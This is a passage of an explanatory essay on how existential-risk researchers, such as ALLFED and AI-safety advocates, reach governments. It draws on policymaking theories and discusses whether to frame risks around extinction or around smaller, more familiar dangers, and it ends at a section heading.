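# How existential-risk researchers reach policymakers, and how framing helps or harms cooperation with governments

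## The question and the people involved

Existential-risk researchers study events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, the largest volcanic eruptions, and AI systems that people can no longer control. Most work in universities and small nonprofits. They can estimate a danger and design a remedy, but stockpiling food, deflecting an asteroid or licensing a technology usually takes a government, so some of them try to reach officials and legislators. These researchers disagree about whom to approach and whether to say outright that they are worried about extinction.

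### The ALLFED exchange

Both questions came up in late 2018 in the comments under a fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. *Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) Progress Report* (Denkenberger, 2018) reviewed the year at ALLFED, a charity that plans how to feed everyone if a catastrophe dims the sun or shuts down industry. ALLFED proposed what it then called alternate foods: protein from microbes that live on natural gas, sugar and leaf protein from crop waste, and perhaps seaweed. It had just hired its first full-time employee.

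On 21 November, the day the post went up, a reader wrote that the biggest question about ALLFED had always been how it would reach policymakers. The reader was pleasantly surprised that the year's work included a talk at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and asked whether the officials there had taken the ideas seriously.

The commenter also objected to Denkenberger's statement that keeping most mammal species alive is much easier than feeding all people. The statement is unsurprising, since a species needs only a breeding population to survive, while feeding all people means feeding billions. But a hurried or hostile reader could mistake it for a plan to save the animals and let some people starve. The commenter advised against any wording that implied such a trade, partly because ALLFED needs to work with governments, which weighed against "presenting ideas in controversial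 ways".

ALLFED reworded the passage within six hours. Denkenberger now wrote that it is technically feasible to feed everyone at least twice over, so alternate foods could keep all humans alive and preserve many other species. The charity gave up no claim that mattered to its work, and the new sentence is arguably better advertising than the old one.

The answer about DARPA was less encouraging. The meeting was about a 10% fall in global agricultural output, so the speaker started there and then moved on to outright collapse. ALLFED had found it hard to get people outside effective altruism to take anything above 10% seriously. The audience seemed engaged, but little follow-up came of the talk. One talk with no comparison doesn't show whether a blunter opening would have done better or worse.

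A month later, on 21 December, Ray Taylor posted a much longer reply. *EA resilience to catastrophes and ALLFED's case study*, a 2022 post by the charity's director of operations, names Taylor and David Denkenberger as its two co-founders. It credits Denkenberger with the models and engineering, and Taylor with experience in health, development and disaster preparedness. Denkenberger almost certainly wrote the shorter answer of 22 November, since its writer had given the talk and reworded the post. Taylor addressed the reader only as Aaron, probably Aaron Gertler, who ran the forum while working at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a period that ended in December 2021, according to the Centre's staff page.

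Taylor began by saying that ALLFED did not want a "Yellow Brick Road" leading to "a grand figure with no practical power". In *The Wizard of Oz*, travellers follow that road to a supposedly mighty wizard and find an ordinary man working levers behind a curtain. Reaching the people who do have power, Taylor said, takes a long chain of steps. The science comes first, then an economic justification. The proposal has to be affordable in the policy climate of the day and carry no serious political risk. It has to get through Congress or Parliament before the administration changes. After that, nothing must divert the effort or the funding.

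A proposal can be likely to pass each step in a chain like this and still be unlikely to pass them all. To use invented numbers, a proposal with a four-in-five chance at each of five independent steps has about a one-in-three chance of reaching the end.

Taylor had reasons to expect the governmental links to be weak. ALLFED wanted preparation for risks considered over a century or a millennium, while elections and finance ministries run on much shorter cycles. No politician expects to be blamed for failing to prepare for a global catastrophe, and disaster preparedness becomes an electoral issue mainly when a government has visibly botched its response to a disaster, as with Hurricane Katrina. He reported that in simulation exercises, governments focused on themselves, each other and the media during the crucial first weeks of a crisis, and seldom thought ahead to the harvests that would fail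 some months later. He concluded that preparation mattered more than response, and that reinsurers, financial markets, industry and academics mattered more, relative to government, than ALLFED had first thought. He still thought government would almost certainly be important once a catastrophe came.

He also explained why ALLFED emphasised global catastrophic risk over existential risk, although it did not think existential risk less important. He said policymakers need to hear about things they can conceive of and grapple with, need protection from press attacks for being "too sci-fi", and need justifications their own finance people will find realistic. The first reason is about understanding, but the other two concern what happens after the meeting, when a journalist or the budget office asks why an official is spending time on this. Even an official who privately accepts the whole argument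 may still need a version that a sceptical colleague would take seriously.

Volcanoes suited all three purposes. Taylor named the eruptions of Laki in Iceland in 1783 and Tambora in Indonesia in 1815. Tambora ruined harvests in Europe and North America the following summer. Politicians can relate to events that have already happened. He wrote that they also readily accept that another eruption of Tambora's size, 7 on the eight-point scale volcanologists use, will happen some day. Volcanologists also already had channels into government, because even small eruptions threaten aviation.

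Taylor asked readers to treat all this as illustrative because he had written quickly and without references. It is one practitioner's account of one small charity's first years. ALLFED has kept to the choice, though. On its current website, it still uses the term "global catastrophic risks" and gives large volcanic eruptions as its first example.

The right remedy can depend on the size of the disaster, a difficulty with the approach that nobody in the thread raised. In the comments under the 2022 post, someone asked why ALLFED was not deploying emergency food after the invasion of Ukraine. The reply was that the charity looks mainly at shocks above 10% of global calories, because trading grain is much cheaper for smaller ones, especially regional ones, and resilient foods are for when trade fails. At the DARPA talk, the largest shortfall that outsiders would take seriously was about the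 smallest for which ALLFED's remedy was needed. An official persuaded to prepare for a 10% loss might sensibly seek better trade agreements and do nothing more.

### Existential risk, global catastrophic risk and framing

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Such a loss could happen even if people survive, for example through a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a permanent worldwide tyranny. A global catastrophic risk, or GCR, is a risk of death or ruin on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity would recover. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt within two centuries.

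The two sets overlap heavily, and much of the same preparation serves both, but they give different reasons for acting. For someone worried about existential risk, most of the loss lies in the generations who would never live. Denkenberger's post gives estimates for both people now alive and the far future. Each day sooner that full preparedness was reached would save between 100 and 40,000 lives in expectation among people now alive, and would raise the value of the far future by between 0.000002% and 0.002%. A finance ministry has some use for the first figure, despite its wide range, but no way to account for the second.

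Framing is choosing which aspect of a problem to put first and which words to use. Explicit framing justifies a proposal by citing extinction or loss of human control, while moderated framing justifies the same proposal by citing a smaller, nearer or more familiar risk. To frame its work, ALLFED rewrote a sentence, opened a talk with the smaller shortfall, preferred one technical term to another and used the volcano as its standard example. It told officials about harvests but told donors about the far future on a public forum, where officials could also read it. Whether this difference is ordinary tact or a liability is part of a larger dispute about candour.

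### Who can stop a measure

"Policymaker" can mean a head of government or a junior official who keeps the emergency plans up to date, and the junior official may matter more for a given measure. A practical decision-maker is a person of any rank who can draft, fund, approve or block a specific measure. A symbolic figure is a prominent person whose support is visible but who has none of these powers over the measure. These labels depend on the measure, so a foreign minister may be a practical decision-maker on a treaty but a symbolic figure on grain storage.

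Taylor's list of ALLFED's contacts included Lord Harris, a British peer with a long-standing interest in such disasters, and some civil servants in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. The civil servants were asking for response protocols because they had none and no time to write them. They had far less public standing than a peer, but they had a gap in a plan that a good document could fill. A famous supporter can still help by getting a proposal read by someone who can act on it. Taylor observed that policy people often go by the seniority of scientists when deciding whom to listen to.

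| Who | What they do | How they can stop a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Minister (in the US, a cabinet secretary) | Sets a department's policy and answers for it in public | Declines to adopt it |
| Special adviser | Advises the minister on politics, press and priorities, as a political appointee | Warns that it will look foolish, or keeps it off the minister's desk |
| Career official | Writes the options, works out the detail, carries out the result, and stays when ministers leave | Omits it from the options, or lets it lapse afterwards |
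| Legislator | Introduces, amends and votes on bills | Opposes it, or never introduces it |
| Committee | Takes evidence, rewrites bills and, in the US, largely decides which ones reach the full chamber | Never schedules it |
| Staffer | Reads, filters and often drafts for a legislator or minister | Does not pass it on |
| Finance ministry (in the US, the White House budget office and the appropriations committees share the work) | Controls spending across government | Refuses the money |
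| UN agency | Advises, coordinates and delivers aid, with member states' consent and funds | Cannot block a national law, but can decline a part in an international plan |

Taylor thought the UN could not coordinate a global response because the United States and China would act for themselves and with their allies. He thought its food and refugee agencies might help the 40 to 60 poorest countries, but only until the stocks already in place ran out.

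The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is an example of these powers. ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) summarises the bill, which defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy human civilization at the global scale". It required the President to set up an interagency committee and send Congress a detailed assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks. The bill, which had sponsors from both parties, therefore included "existential risk", the phrase ALLFED was careful with, but put it after "global catastrophic risk", the term ALLFED preferred.

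When a proposal is still only an idea, a staffer can end it by not replying. Outside groups try to make proposals harder to ignore. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that advises on science policy, publicly backed the bill. Its article *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* uses extinction-scale language in the title, but argues in the text from hurricanes, earthquakes, cyberattacks and pandemics.

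Rob Portman, a Republican, then introduced the idea as a bill on 23 June 2022, for himself and Gary Peters, a Democrat. LegiScan's *US SB4488* (2022) also lists one further sponsor from each party. The choice of sponsors mattered more than their number, because Peters chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, to which the bill went, and Portman was its senior Republican. The two senators best placed to block the bill in committee were therefore already sponsoring it.

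The committee asked for a cost estimate on 3 August and received it on 9 November, according to the entry for the Congressional Budget Office's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). The office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected no effect on direct spending, the money that a law commits automatically. It did not estimate the discretionary costs, the money that Congress would have to approve each year for anyone to do the work. A bill in this form gets past the question of affordability more easily and leaves the argument about money to other people in a later year.

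Waiting three months for an estimate used up much of the remaining time. The report of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2022) came out on 13 December, and the bill went on the Senate's calendar as number 638 the same day. A Congress ends in early January, and bills that have not passed by then expire. Portman was also leaving the Senate. The leaders who allot floor time could now stop the bill by not scheduling it, and it did not pass as a separate bill.

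Much of its substance still became law as part of the annual defence authorisation act, which the President signed on 23 December. Taylor's chain doesn't account for a proposal that fails as its own bill but passes within another, usually with parts missing. In this case the central part, the interagency committee, was missing. A question on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open about whether a law setting up the committee would exist before 1 January 2023 closed with the answer "No".

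Congress instead required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to coordinate an assessment across government and report on the cumulative risk over the next thirty years, according to PolicyRisk, a guide to the statute. The law names pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and emerging technologies. Taylor had written of a century or a millennium. Thirty years is still a long time in government, but a department can be asked to plan that far ahead.

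A duty gets funded only if, each year, officials at the agency request the money, the White House budget office keeps the request in the budget, and the appropriations committees approve it. Any of them can deny the work funding without a public vote against it.

Finally, the duty to assess global catastrophic risk has to survive, and the choice to give it to FEMA turned out to matter. The Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026) records that President Trump called for dissolving FEMA in its current form on the fourth day of his second term. He set up a council to review the agency and, at about the same time, dismissed every member of the advisory council that Congress had created for it. The review council approved its final report on 7 May 2026, according to a later Congressional Research Service note. None of this ended the duty, because an executive order cannot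 repeal a statute. But the duty rests with an agency whose own future has been in doubt, for reasons that need not have had anything to do with catastrophic risk.

### The main routes

A route is a repeatable way for research to reach government. Some routes rely on trusted access to officials and others on public pressure. Most organisations use more than one.

- Researchers give written or oral evidence to a legislative committee, which puts their work on the public record and in front of the staff who draft the committee's report.
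- They brief legislators, staffers and officials in private, where a listener can ask naive questions without embarrassment.
- Government research programmes invite outsiders in, as DARPA did with ALLFED and as it now does with two other US agencies in a programme for universities that *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* describes.
- Secondments and fellowships place a researcher inside a department or a legislator's office for some months or years.
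- Expert panels and advisory councils let scientists advise an agency formally, for as long as a minister or president keeps them.
- Researchers draft material that officials lack the time to write, such as a response protocol, a section of a policy paper or the text of a bill.
- Exercises and simulations put officials through a crisis on paper, so that they find the gaps in their plans for themselves.
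- A new risk can enter an existing process, as when Taylor hoped to bring global catastrophes, by way of NASA, into the UN's Sendai framework on disaster risk.
- Campaigns, open letters and press coverage try to make voters care, so that legislators have a reason to.
- Regulators, insurers and firms can act on some risks without waiting for new legislation, and their demands may later bring ministers along.

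ALLFED has tried several of these. By 2022 it had contributed to government policy papers and trained financial regulators and central bankers, which fits Taylor's turn towards finance. In its annual review, ALLFED (2024) counted fifteen scientific papers and more than 90 media articles. In *ALLFED emergency appeal*, Denkenberger (2025) asked for $800,000 to keep the team together, as funders' priorities shifted towards AI safety. Taylor's chain began with the science and ended with a government keeping up its funding, and the researchers need salaries throughout.

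## What theories of policymaking predict about researchers' influence

Ray Taylor's chain of steps for ALLFED resembles a textbook picture of policymaking, in which officials identify a problem, list the remedies, predict what each would do and choose the best. *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), a National Research Council review of research on how officials use evidence, found broad agreement that governments seldom work like this. Hardly anyone in government can apply a finding alone, because others have to agree and they want different things. There are exceptions, such as using census results to allocate seats in Congress. But programmes whose federal funding depended on proof that they worked made up less than 0.2% of US non-military discretionary spending in 2011.

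The panel found no accepted theory to replace the textbook picture. Several partial accounts exist, each about a different obstacle, and they don't all imply the same advice for researchers.

### Problems, proposals and politics

In the late 1970s, the American political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington to find out why some subjects get officials' attention and others don't. He published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984. He started from the older "garbage can" model of organisations, which he explains in a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*. In this model, problems, solutions and people drift through an organisation more or less independently. Staff may promote a solution because it would expand their unit, then look for a problem to attach it to.

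Kingdon's own version has three streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that officials think they should do something about, perhaps because a statistic has moved or a disaster has happened. The policy stream contains specialists' proposals, and the politics stream covers elections, changes of administration, public mood and organised interests. A policy window opens when the three come together, so that officials are paying attention to a problem, have a workable proposal and see some advantage in adopting it. Some windows open on a schedule, as with an annual budget. Others open without warning, and most close before anyone uses them.

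Researchers do most of their work in the policy stream. Kingdon compared it to a "primeval soup" in which academics, congressional staffers and budget analysts try out ideas on one another over lunch, in papers and at hearings. They redraft proposals, combine them with others and present them again, a process he called "softening up" that can take years. The proposals that survive are ones that specialists think would work, that fit their values and that look affordable and politically tolerable. If officials first hear of an idea the day after a disaster, it hasn't been through this process, and their attention will probably move on before anyone finishes a draft. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, therefore advises having a solution ready before officials turn their attention to the problem.

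Kingdon also distinguished visible participants, such as presidents and prominent legislators, from hidden ones, such as career officials and academics. Visible participants largely determine which subjects come up, while hidden ones determine which options are available for dealing with them. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) still counts academics among the hidden "policy entrepreneurs", people who invest their time and reputation in a proposal.

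If Kingdon is right, ready proposals and existing relationships with officials should matter more than new findings. When a government acts on a catastrophic risk, the measure should usually have been proposed before the event that made it urgent, and its backers should already know those officials. Several cases in which a new paper led straight to a law, with no earlier draft or contacts, would count against him. A single success or failure is much weaker evidence, because anyone looking back can find Kingdon's three streams and a window in it. Cairney complains that most scholars who use the theory apply it superficially, without connecting its concepts to their results.

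Existential risks don't fit the theory well. A catastrophe would come too late to open a useful policy window, so advocates have to wait for a smaller event, which may call for a smaller remedy, as with ALLFED's 10% shortfall. Scheduled windows don't depend on a disaster, which helps explain why Congress enacted the duty to assess global catastrophic risk in 2022 as part of the defence bill it passes every year.

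### Expert networks and uncertain governments

Kingdon says less about why officials should believe one group of specialists over another. In his introduction to a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) argued that some networks of experts gain influence because governments don't know their own interests.

Haas called these networks epistemic communities. Their members have recognised expertise and share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project they think will improve human welfare. Economists as a whole don't qualify, since they share methods without sharing values, but a school of economists committed to one programme might. Haas thought that, unlike members of an interest group, those of an epistemic community would withdraw from a policy debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs.

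The mechanism starts when a government lacks the technical knowledge to tell which policies serve its interests. In the 1980s, for example, a government had to understand the chemistry of the ozone layer before it could tell whether a ban on certain refrigerants was good or bad for it. Officials often don't recognise such gaps until a shock exposes them. A shock also disrupts ordinary politics, because leaders can't be sure who their allies are or which position will keep them in power, and established procedures may stop working. Experts can then explain what is happening, who stands to lose and what each option would probably do. If some of them take jobs in ministries or international secretariats, their influence can outlast the crisis.

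Haas acknowledged that scholars disagree about whose advice leaders follow in a crisis. Organisation theorists expect leaders to defer to whoever has credible technical advice, while a more political school expects them to defer only to advice that serves their existing goals. Haas thought the second group underestimated how often leaders don't know which course would serve those goals.

Experts should therefore have most influence where officials are uncertain and the experts agree. Haas wrote that politics tends to settle the issue when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions. Some existential-risk researchers meet his definition better than others. Volcanologists agree that another eruption of Tambora's size will happen, though their estimates of when differ, while AI researchers disagree about whether loss of control is even likely. On Haas's account, that disagreement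 could reduce AI researchers' influence more than any choice of words could.

Haas also thought that the distribution of power between states limits what any network can achieve. In *Existential Risk*, a thesis covering 2015 to 2024, Kalish (2025) argued that great-power competition had sidelined AI safety experts in the United States and China. In the United States, early openness to safety regulation under President Biden gave way to political fragmentation and pressure to deregulate. In China, experts worked inside official institutions and the state backed ethical principles for AI, but policy put ideological conformity and national security first. This evidence comes from one thesis on two countries, and pressure to deregulate might have had much the same effect without any rivalry.

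Nuclear arms control is a counterexample. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) argued that American experts played a key role during the Cold War in creating the understanding of arms control that the superpowers came to share. Adler described these experts as several factions with enough common ground to oppose the same rivals, which suggests that a network needs less agreement than Haas's definition implies.

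The two cases are compatible if governments' responses depend on what they must give up to follow the advice. Under arms control, both superpowers would accept limits, and each would face a lower chance of destruction. Following much AI safety advice would require a government to slow down in a field where it hopes to lead, with no assurance that its rival will do the same. If this explanation is right, governments are likely to set experts aside mainly when following their advice would mean losing ground to a competitor. Storing food would put a government at much less of a disadvantage than delaying a powerful technology.

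It is harder to say how often expert networks succeed. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observed that most of the research consists of single case studies, narrowly focused on groups of scientists. Such studies can show how a network gained influence, but they can't be used to estimate a success rate, especially if scholars prefer to write about networks that succeeded. Success in Haas's sense may also be incomplete. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) combined his theory with Kingdon's. In their account, expert networks define problems, while other groups supply solutions and push for their adoption. A network could therefore persuade a whole government that volcanoes threaten the harvest and still have no plan in the policy stream.

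### When Congress calls on academics

Dye's *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty* examined who testified at about 61,000 US congressional hearings between 1969 and 2021. Academics were uncommon witnesses. Researchers from the most research-intensive universities appeared at 21% of hearings and made up 18% of the witnesses at those hearings.

Dye expected academics' share of influence to depend on how new the subject was. Think tanks need donors and federal agencies need budgets, so both concentrate on subjects that politicians already care about. Academics advance by publishing original work that other academics respect, so they can spend years on a problem no committee has heard of. When such a problem suddenly reaches Congress, they are among the few people who know anything about it. If it keeps coming up, other organisations develop their own expertise and present it in a form that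 busy staffers find easier to use.

Dye measured novelty by comparing each hearing's published summary with summaries of earlier hearings on the same broad topic. The first measure counted words that had never appeared before, such as "blockchain" when it first came up in financial hearings. The second measured how heavily a summary relied on familiar vocabulary. The third used a language model to estimate how much a summary's meaning differed from that of recent hearings, so that a change from "global warming" to "climate change" wouldn't look like a new subject.

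All three measures showed the same pattern. In Dye's example, the House Science Committee, moving from a fairly familiar hearing to a fairly unfamiliar one, by the measure of meaning, raised the predicted share of academic witnesses by about six percentage points. That committee presumably hears from more academics than most. Across all hearings, academics average just under 4% of witnesses, and from that starting point the same statistical relationship implies an increase of about one and a half points, which is still proportionally large. Think tanks and federal agencies made up a smaller share of witnesses when subjects were new, so Congress wasn't simply calling more experts of every kind.

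Being invited to testify doesn't mean a researcher has influence, and many hearings are occasions for grandstanding. Dye argues that staff prepare for hearings and digest the testimony even when members ignore it. The study shows who testified, but the explanation that this depended on who had the knowledge is an inference. Committees might also choose professors for new subjects because the parties haven't taken sides yet and an academic looks like a safe witness.

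If the pattern holds for catastrophic risks, policymakers will be most likely to listen to university researchers early on, before think tanks and agencies displace them as the subject becomes routine. Dye warns that pressing academics to follow current political debates could destroy their advantage. Nonprofits in this field depend on donors, as think tanks do, but some of their donors deliberately look for neglected problems, which gives the nonprofits a reason to study problems before Congress asks about them.

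### Research that officials quote and research that they use

Carol Weiss, an American sociologist who studied how officials used social science, gave reasons to be careful about counting testimony in the record, or a researcher's name in a minister's speech, as success. The National Research Council's panel credits her with a widely used classification of the ways research is used, to which other scholars added symbolic use.

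| Kind of use | What officials do | An example from food security |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Apply a finding to a particular decision | Set the size of a grain reserve from a model of crop losses |
| Conceptual | Come to think differently about a problem | Start asking how long food stocks would last whenever they plan for a disaster |
| Symbolic | Collect or cite research to defend a settled position, or to delay | Praise the model, promise a review and leave the reserve as it was |

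Weiss thought instrumental use was rare. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of her 1979 article, lists eight conditions that must all hold for commissioned research to solve a problem directly, and they seldom do. These include a well-defined decision and someone responsible for making it. The findings also have to be clear, arrive while that person is working on the issue, and not go against strong political interests.

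Weiss considered conceptual use much more common. In a 1977 article quoted in the education magazine Kappan, she wrote that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". But she had reservations, because ideas lose their caveats as they spread gradually through government, and false or oversimplified ideas spread too. She suggested that the result might sometimes be called "endarkenment".

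A leader can therefore quote a researcher and change nothing. Haas described similar behaviour in officials who cite expert uncertainty to justify waiting, or call in advisers who can share the blame later. The panel agreed with the political scientist William Gormley that officials are more likely to use research to justify an opinion than to form one. A leader who doesn't intend to act might give the same speech as one who does, so the speech is weak evidence of intent. A new budget line, a clause in a bill or an official responsible for the work would be much better evidence.

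Symbolic use of evidence can still affect debate and policy. The panel pointed out that when one side argues from evidence, its opponents find that evidence harder to ignore. Haas thought that experts whom leaders called in for political reasons sometimes moved policy further than the leaders intended.

If Weiss is right, records should contain many more mentions of researchers than measures traceable to their work. The kinds of use will be hard to separate in interviews because, as the panel noted, officials probably can't sharply distinguish between the ways they use knowledge. A study that follows up after a few months may also miss conceptual influence that takes years to appear.

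### Advisers and advocates

Researchers also have to decide what kind of help to offer. Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, set out four roles in *The Honest Broker* (2007). A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no interest in their use. A science arbiter answers factual questions from officials, such as how much a given eruption would cool the summer. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy. An honest broker of policy alternatives explains the available choices, including ones the broker dislikes, and leaves the decision to officials. Pielke thought that being an honest broker usually takes a committee of people with different views, because one person rarely knows every option or represents them all fairly.

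He accepted open advocacy as a normal part of democracy but objected to what he called stealth issue advocacy, in which a researcher claims to be reporting only the science while steering the listener towards a favoured policy. Officials who notice this have reason to reconsider everything the researcher told them earlier. The damage can spread to colleagues, since opponents of the policy learn to attack the science instead of arguing about values and costs.

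Moving between roles is risky for the same reason. Someone who answers a committee's technical questions in March and leads a campaign for one bill in June may have been honest both times, but a staffer can't easily tell whether the campaign shaped the earlier answers. Existential-risk researchers commonly do both. Haas treated shared values and a practical project as part of what makes an expert network effective. Under Pielke's argument, researchers can keep these commitments as long as they state them openly.

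Pielke argued mostly from examples and political theory, and didn't measure how much trust researchers lose when they hide their advocacy. His argument implies that officials would react worse to hidden advocacy than to advocacy declared at the start. If experiments or interviews found that officials distrust both equally, neutrality would matter more than candour about one's position.

### Presenting a danger as a threat to survival

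Securitisation theory describes a different risk, that officials believe the warning and treat it as a security problem. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, someone presents an issue as an existential threat to something valued, such as a state. The issue is securitised only if the relevant audience accepts the claim. Leaders then gain permission for measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy, emergency spending or limits on rights.

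Their "existential threat" is broader than existential risk as researchers use the term. It includes an invasion that would end a state's independence, even if almost everyone survives. A danger to humanity gives governments a reason to cooperate, but a minister is responsible for one country and may hear the same warning as a reason to get ahead of the others. Once governments focus on protecting the nation, they begin to see foreign researchers as possible sources of leaks and foreign stockpiles as an advantage for rivals.

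In 1946, nuclear weapons led the United States both to propose international control of atomic energy and to pass a law that made atomic information secret even from Britain, its wartime partner. The issue received priority and money along with the secrecy. Wæver concluded that it is usually better to return an issue to ordinary politics, where people can argue about it openly, though the theory doesn't rule out that some emergencies justify emergency powers.

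Explicit framing invites a security response because it is about survival, but moderated framing can provoke one too if the smaller, more familiar risk is that a rival will gain an advantage, which complicates the choice between them. The theory would predict that when governments accept a survival argument, money and authority increase while publication and foreign cooperation decrease. If money and authority increased without those decreases, there would be much less reason to worry about rivalry.

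### A food plan for a volcanic winter

Suppose a group of university researchers wants its government to prepare for a volcanic eruption several times the size of Tambora's. Such an eruption would dim the sun and ruin harvests for two or three years. Their plan calls for a grain reserve, contracts with factories that could turn wood or crop waste into food, an agreement with neighbouring countries to keep trade open, and one official in charge. The theories all imply that the researchers should go to the career official who maintains the national emergency plan, but differ on most of what would happen next.

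Kingdon's theory suggests that the group should write the plan now, show it to budget staff, shorten it if they object and attach it to the next scheduled review of emergency planning. The group should also keep a two-page version ready for the week after a poor harvest or a small eruption. Haas's theory suggests that it should spend the year getting volcanologists, crop modellers and nutritionists to agree on one estimate of the shortfall. Kingdon's approach risks a public dispute between experts just as ministers start to listen, while Haas's risks having no draft ready at that point. Taylor reported that politicians readily accept that large eruptions happen, so Kingdon's approach seems better here. There is more doubt about whether the factories would work, and a small trial might settle that better than a joint statement.

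If Dye is right, the best messenger changes over time. A professor is well placed to testify at the first hearing on volcanic winter, but by the fifth the committee will probably prefer a think tank or the food ministry's own analysts. Researchers would then do well to train the people who take over from them, although Kingdon's emphasis on long relationships is a reason to stay in touch.

If the prime minister praises the plan at a conference, Kingdon would count that as real progress, since visible politicians decide what gets attention. Weiss would ask whether the ministry has assigned anyone to carry it out. Both could be right, and the sensible response is to use the publicity at once to ask for the official and the budget line, before the speech becomes all the government does.

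Pielke would ask whether the group is explaining the options or promoting the reserve. A fair list of options would include doing nothing, or only improving the trade agreements. Kingdon's policy entrepreneur would instead keep promoting one favoured plan. The group could leave the list to an independent panel and campaign openly for the reserve, but staffers would realise the panel wasn't independent if the same people ran both and hadn't disclosed it.

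The sharpest conflict is over whether to call the eruption a threat to the nation's survival. Doing so might bring in the defence ministry and fund the whole reserve within a year. But the ministry might also classify the size of the stocks, and neighbouring governments could see the buying as hoarding and ban their own exports, which would undo the trade agreement. Presenting the plan as ordinary disaster preparedness avoids this, but the reserve would then have to compete for money every year with flood defences, which voters can see. A country that grows most of its own food could perhaps risk taking the defence ministry's money, but for one that imports half its food, the trade agreement is probably worth more than the reserve.

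## The arguments over whom to approach and how plainly to speak

ALLFED's founders talked to officials about harvests and volcanoes, and mostly raised the far future with donors. Other people who want governments to act on existential risk, especially those working on AI, think this sort of tact does more harm than good. Both positions depend on several premises, some much better supported than others.

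Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, executive director of the French AI safety think tank CeSIA according to his OECD profile, has tried both approaches. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), he drew on two years of meetings with European and international institutions to argue that advocates should speak more plainly and much more often. He told readers to discount this somewhat because his organisation does that kind of work, and some of what he reports supports the opposing view.

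### The case for starting with a smaller risk

Supporters of moderated framing generally argue that officials fear ridicule if they act on talk of extinction, and that they give outsiders so few meetings that one bad impression can end the relationship. They add that officials can adopt a measure without accepting the deepest reason for it, so a researcher should offer whichever reason officials find easiest to accept. This argument also requires that the smaller risk presented to officials justify the same measure as the risk of extinction, a premise supporters usually leave unstated.

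Ridicule is a real risk, but it varies from place to place. Taylor worried about attacks in the press. According to Segerie, Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, reported something similar after a summit in Delhi. He said that talk of very powerful AI is impolite and a little discrediting in global policy circles, because people hear "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, as an American imperial idea. In the US Congress, about 40 sitting members had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023, so legislators there have less reason to worry about looking odd.

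Around ten civil society organisations drafted a joint submission to an international consultation on AI. Most had signed a public call for "red lines", limits that AI developers must never cross. Because access to policymakers is scarce, they wanted the submission to help them gain it, and they worried that senior officials who disputed one named risk would dismiss the whole document. The final text therefore named no risks, not even cyberattacks, though it referred repeatedly to a "shared understanding of unacceptable risks". Segerie spent two weeks deciding whether CeSIA should sign, and pushed for the text to name the risks. CeSIA declined and sent its own submission, which named them. Segerie called the others thoughtful people making a defensible bet.

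Having few chances to meet policymakers is a good reason for researchers to be cautious only if someone uses a later meeting to say what they left out. Otherwise, the researchers have used their limited access only for an introduction.

The third premise has the best theoretical support. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle what to do and leave open why. They proposed such agreements between AI policy researchers who worry about present harms and those who worry about later catastrophes. They thought this approach suits urgent problems where the underlying dispute looks unlikely to end soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their precedents. They also cited the risk researcher Seth Baum, who argued that measures against long-term catastrophes often bring benefits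 sooner, so supporters needn't share the underlying reasons. For example, a grain reserve also helps in an ordinary bad year.

Stix and Maas acknowledged three risks. The agreement may break when circumstances change, because nobody defined its limits. Settling quickly on one policy may cut short discussions that would have led both sides to a better one. Careless drafters may agree only that developers should be responsible, which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas called this last outcome the worst of both worlds, and the joint submission looks uncomfortably close to it.

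The two groups of researchers know that their reasons differ, but an official who has heard only about terrorists doesn't know that the researcher's main reason is something else. The official may feel tricked on finding out. This comes close to what Pielke called stealth issue advocacy. A researcher can avoid most of the problem by briefly mentioning the larger worries before arguing from the smaller one.

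The weakest premise is the unstated one, that measures against bioweapons would also address loss of control. Testing AI systems before release would help with both, though the tests would differ. Screening orders for synthetic DNA helps against bioweapons but does little about loss of control. A limit on building the most capable systems is hard to justify without mentioning loss of control. ALLFED had the same problem with its 10% food shortfall, because better trade agreements might be enough to deal with a shortfall of that size.

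Supporters can answer that officials who become interested in a smaller risk will go on to consider the larger ones. An American commenter on Segerie's essay recommended opening with a terrorist cell or rogue state that uses AI to make a biological or nuclear weapon. The commenter had convinced someone in politics this way, and couldn't name anyone who had done so by talking about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The commenter expected, with low confidence, that whoever drafted the eventual law would include the other risks. In Segerie's experience, though, ministerial advisers took cyberattacks more seriously after Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model with strong hacking abilities, but their concern didn't extend to other risks. He lists what moves an adviser from cyberattacks to loss of control as an open research question.

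### The case for naming extinction

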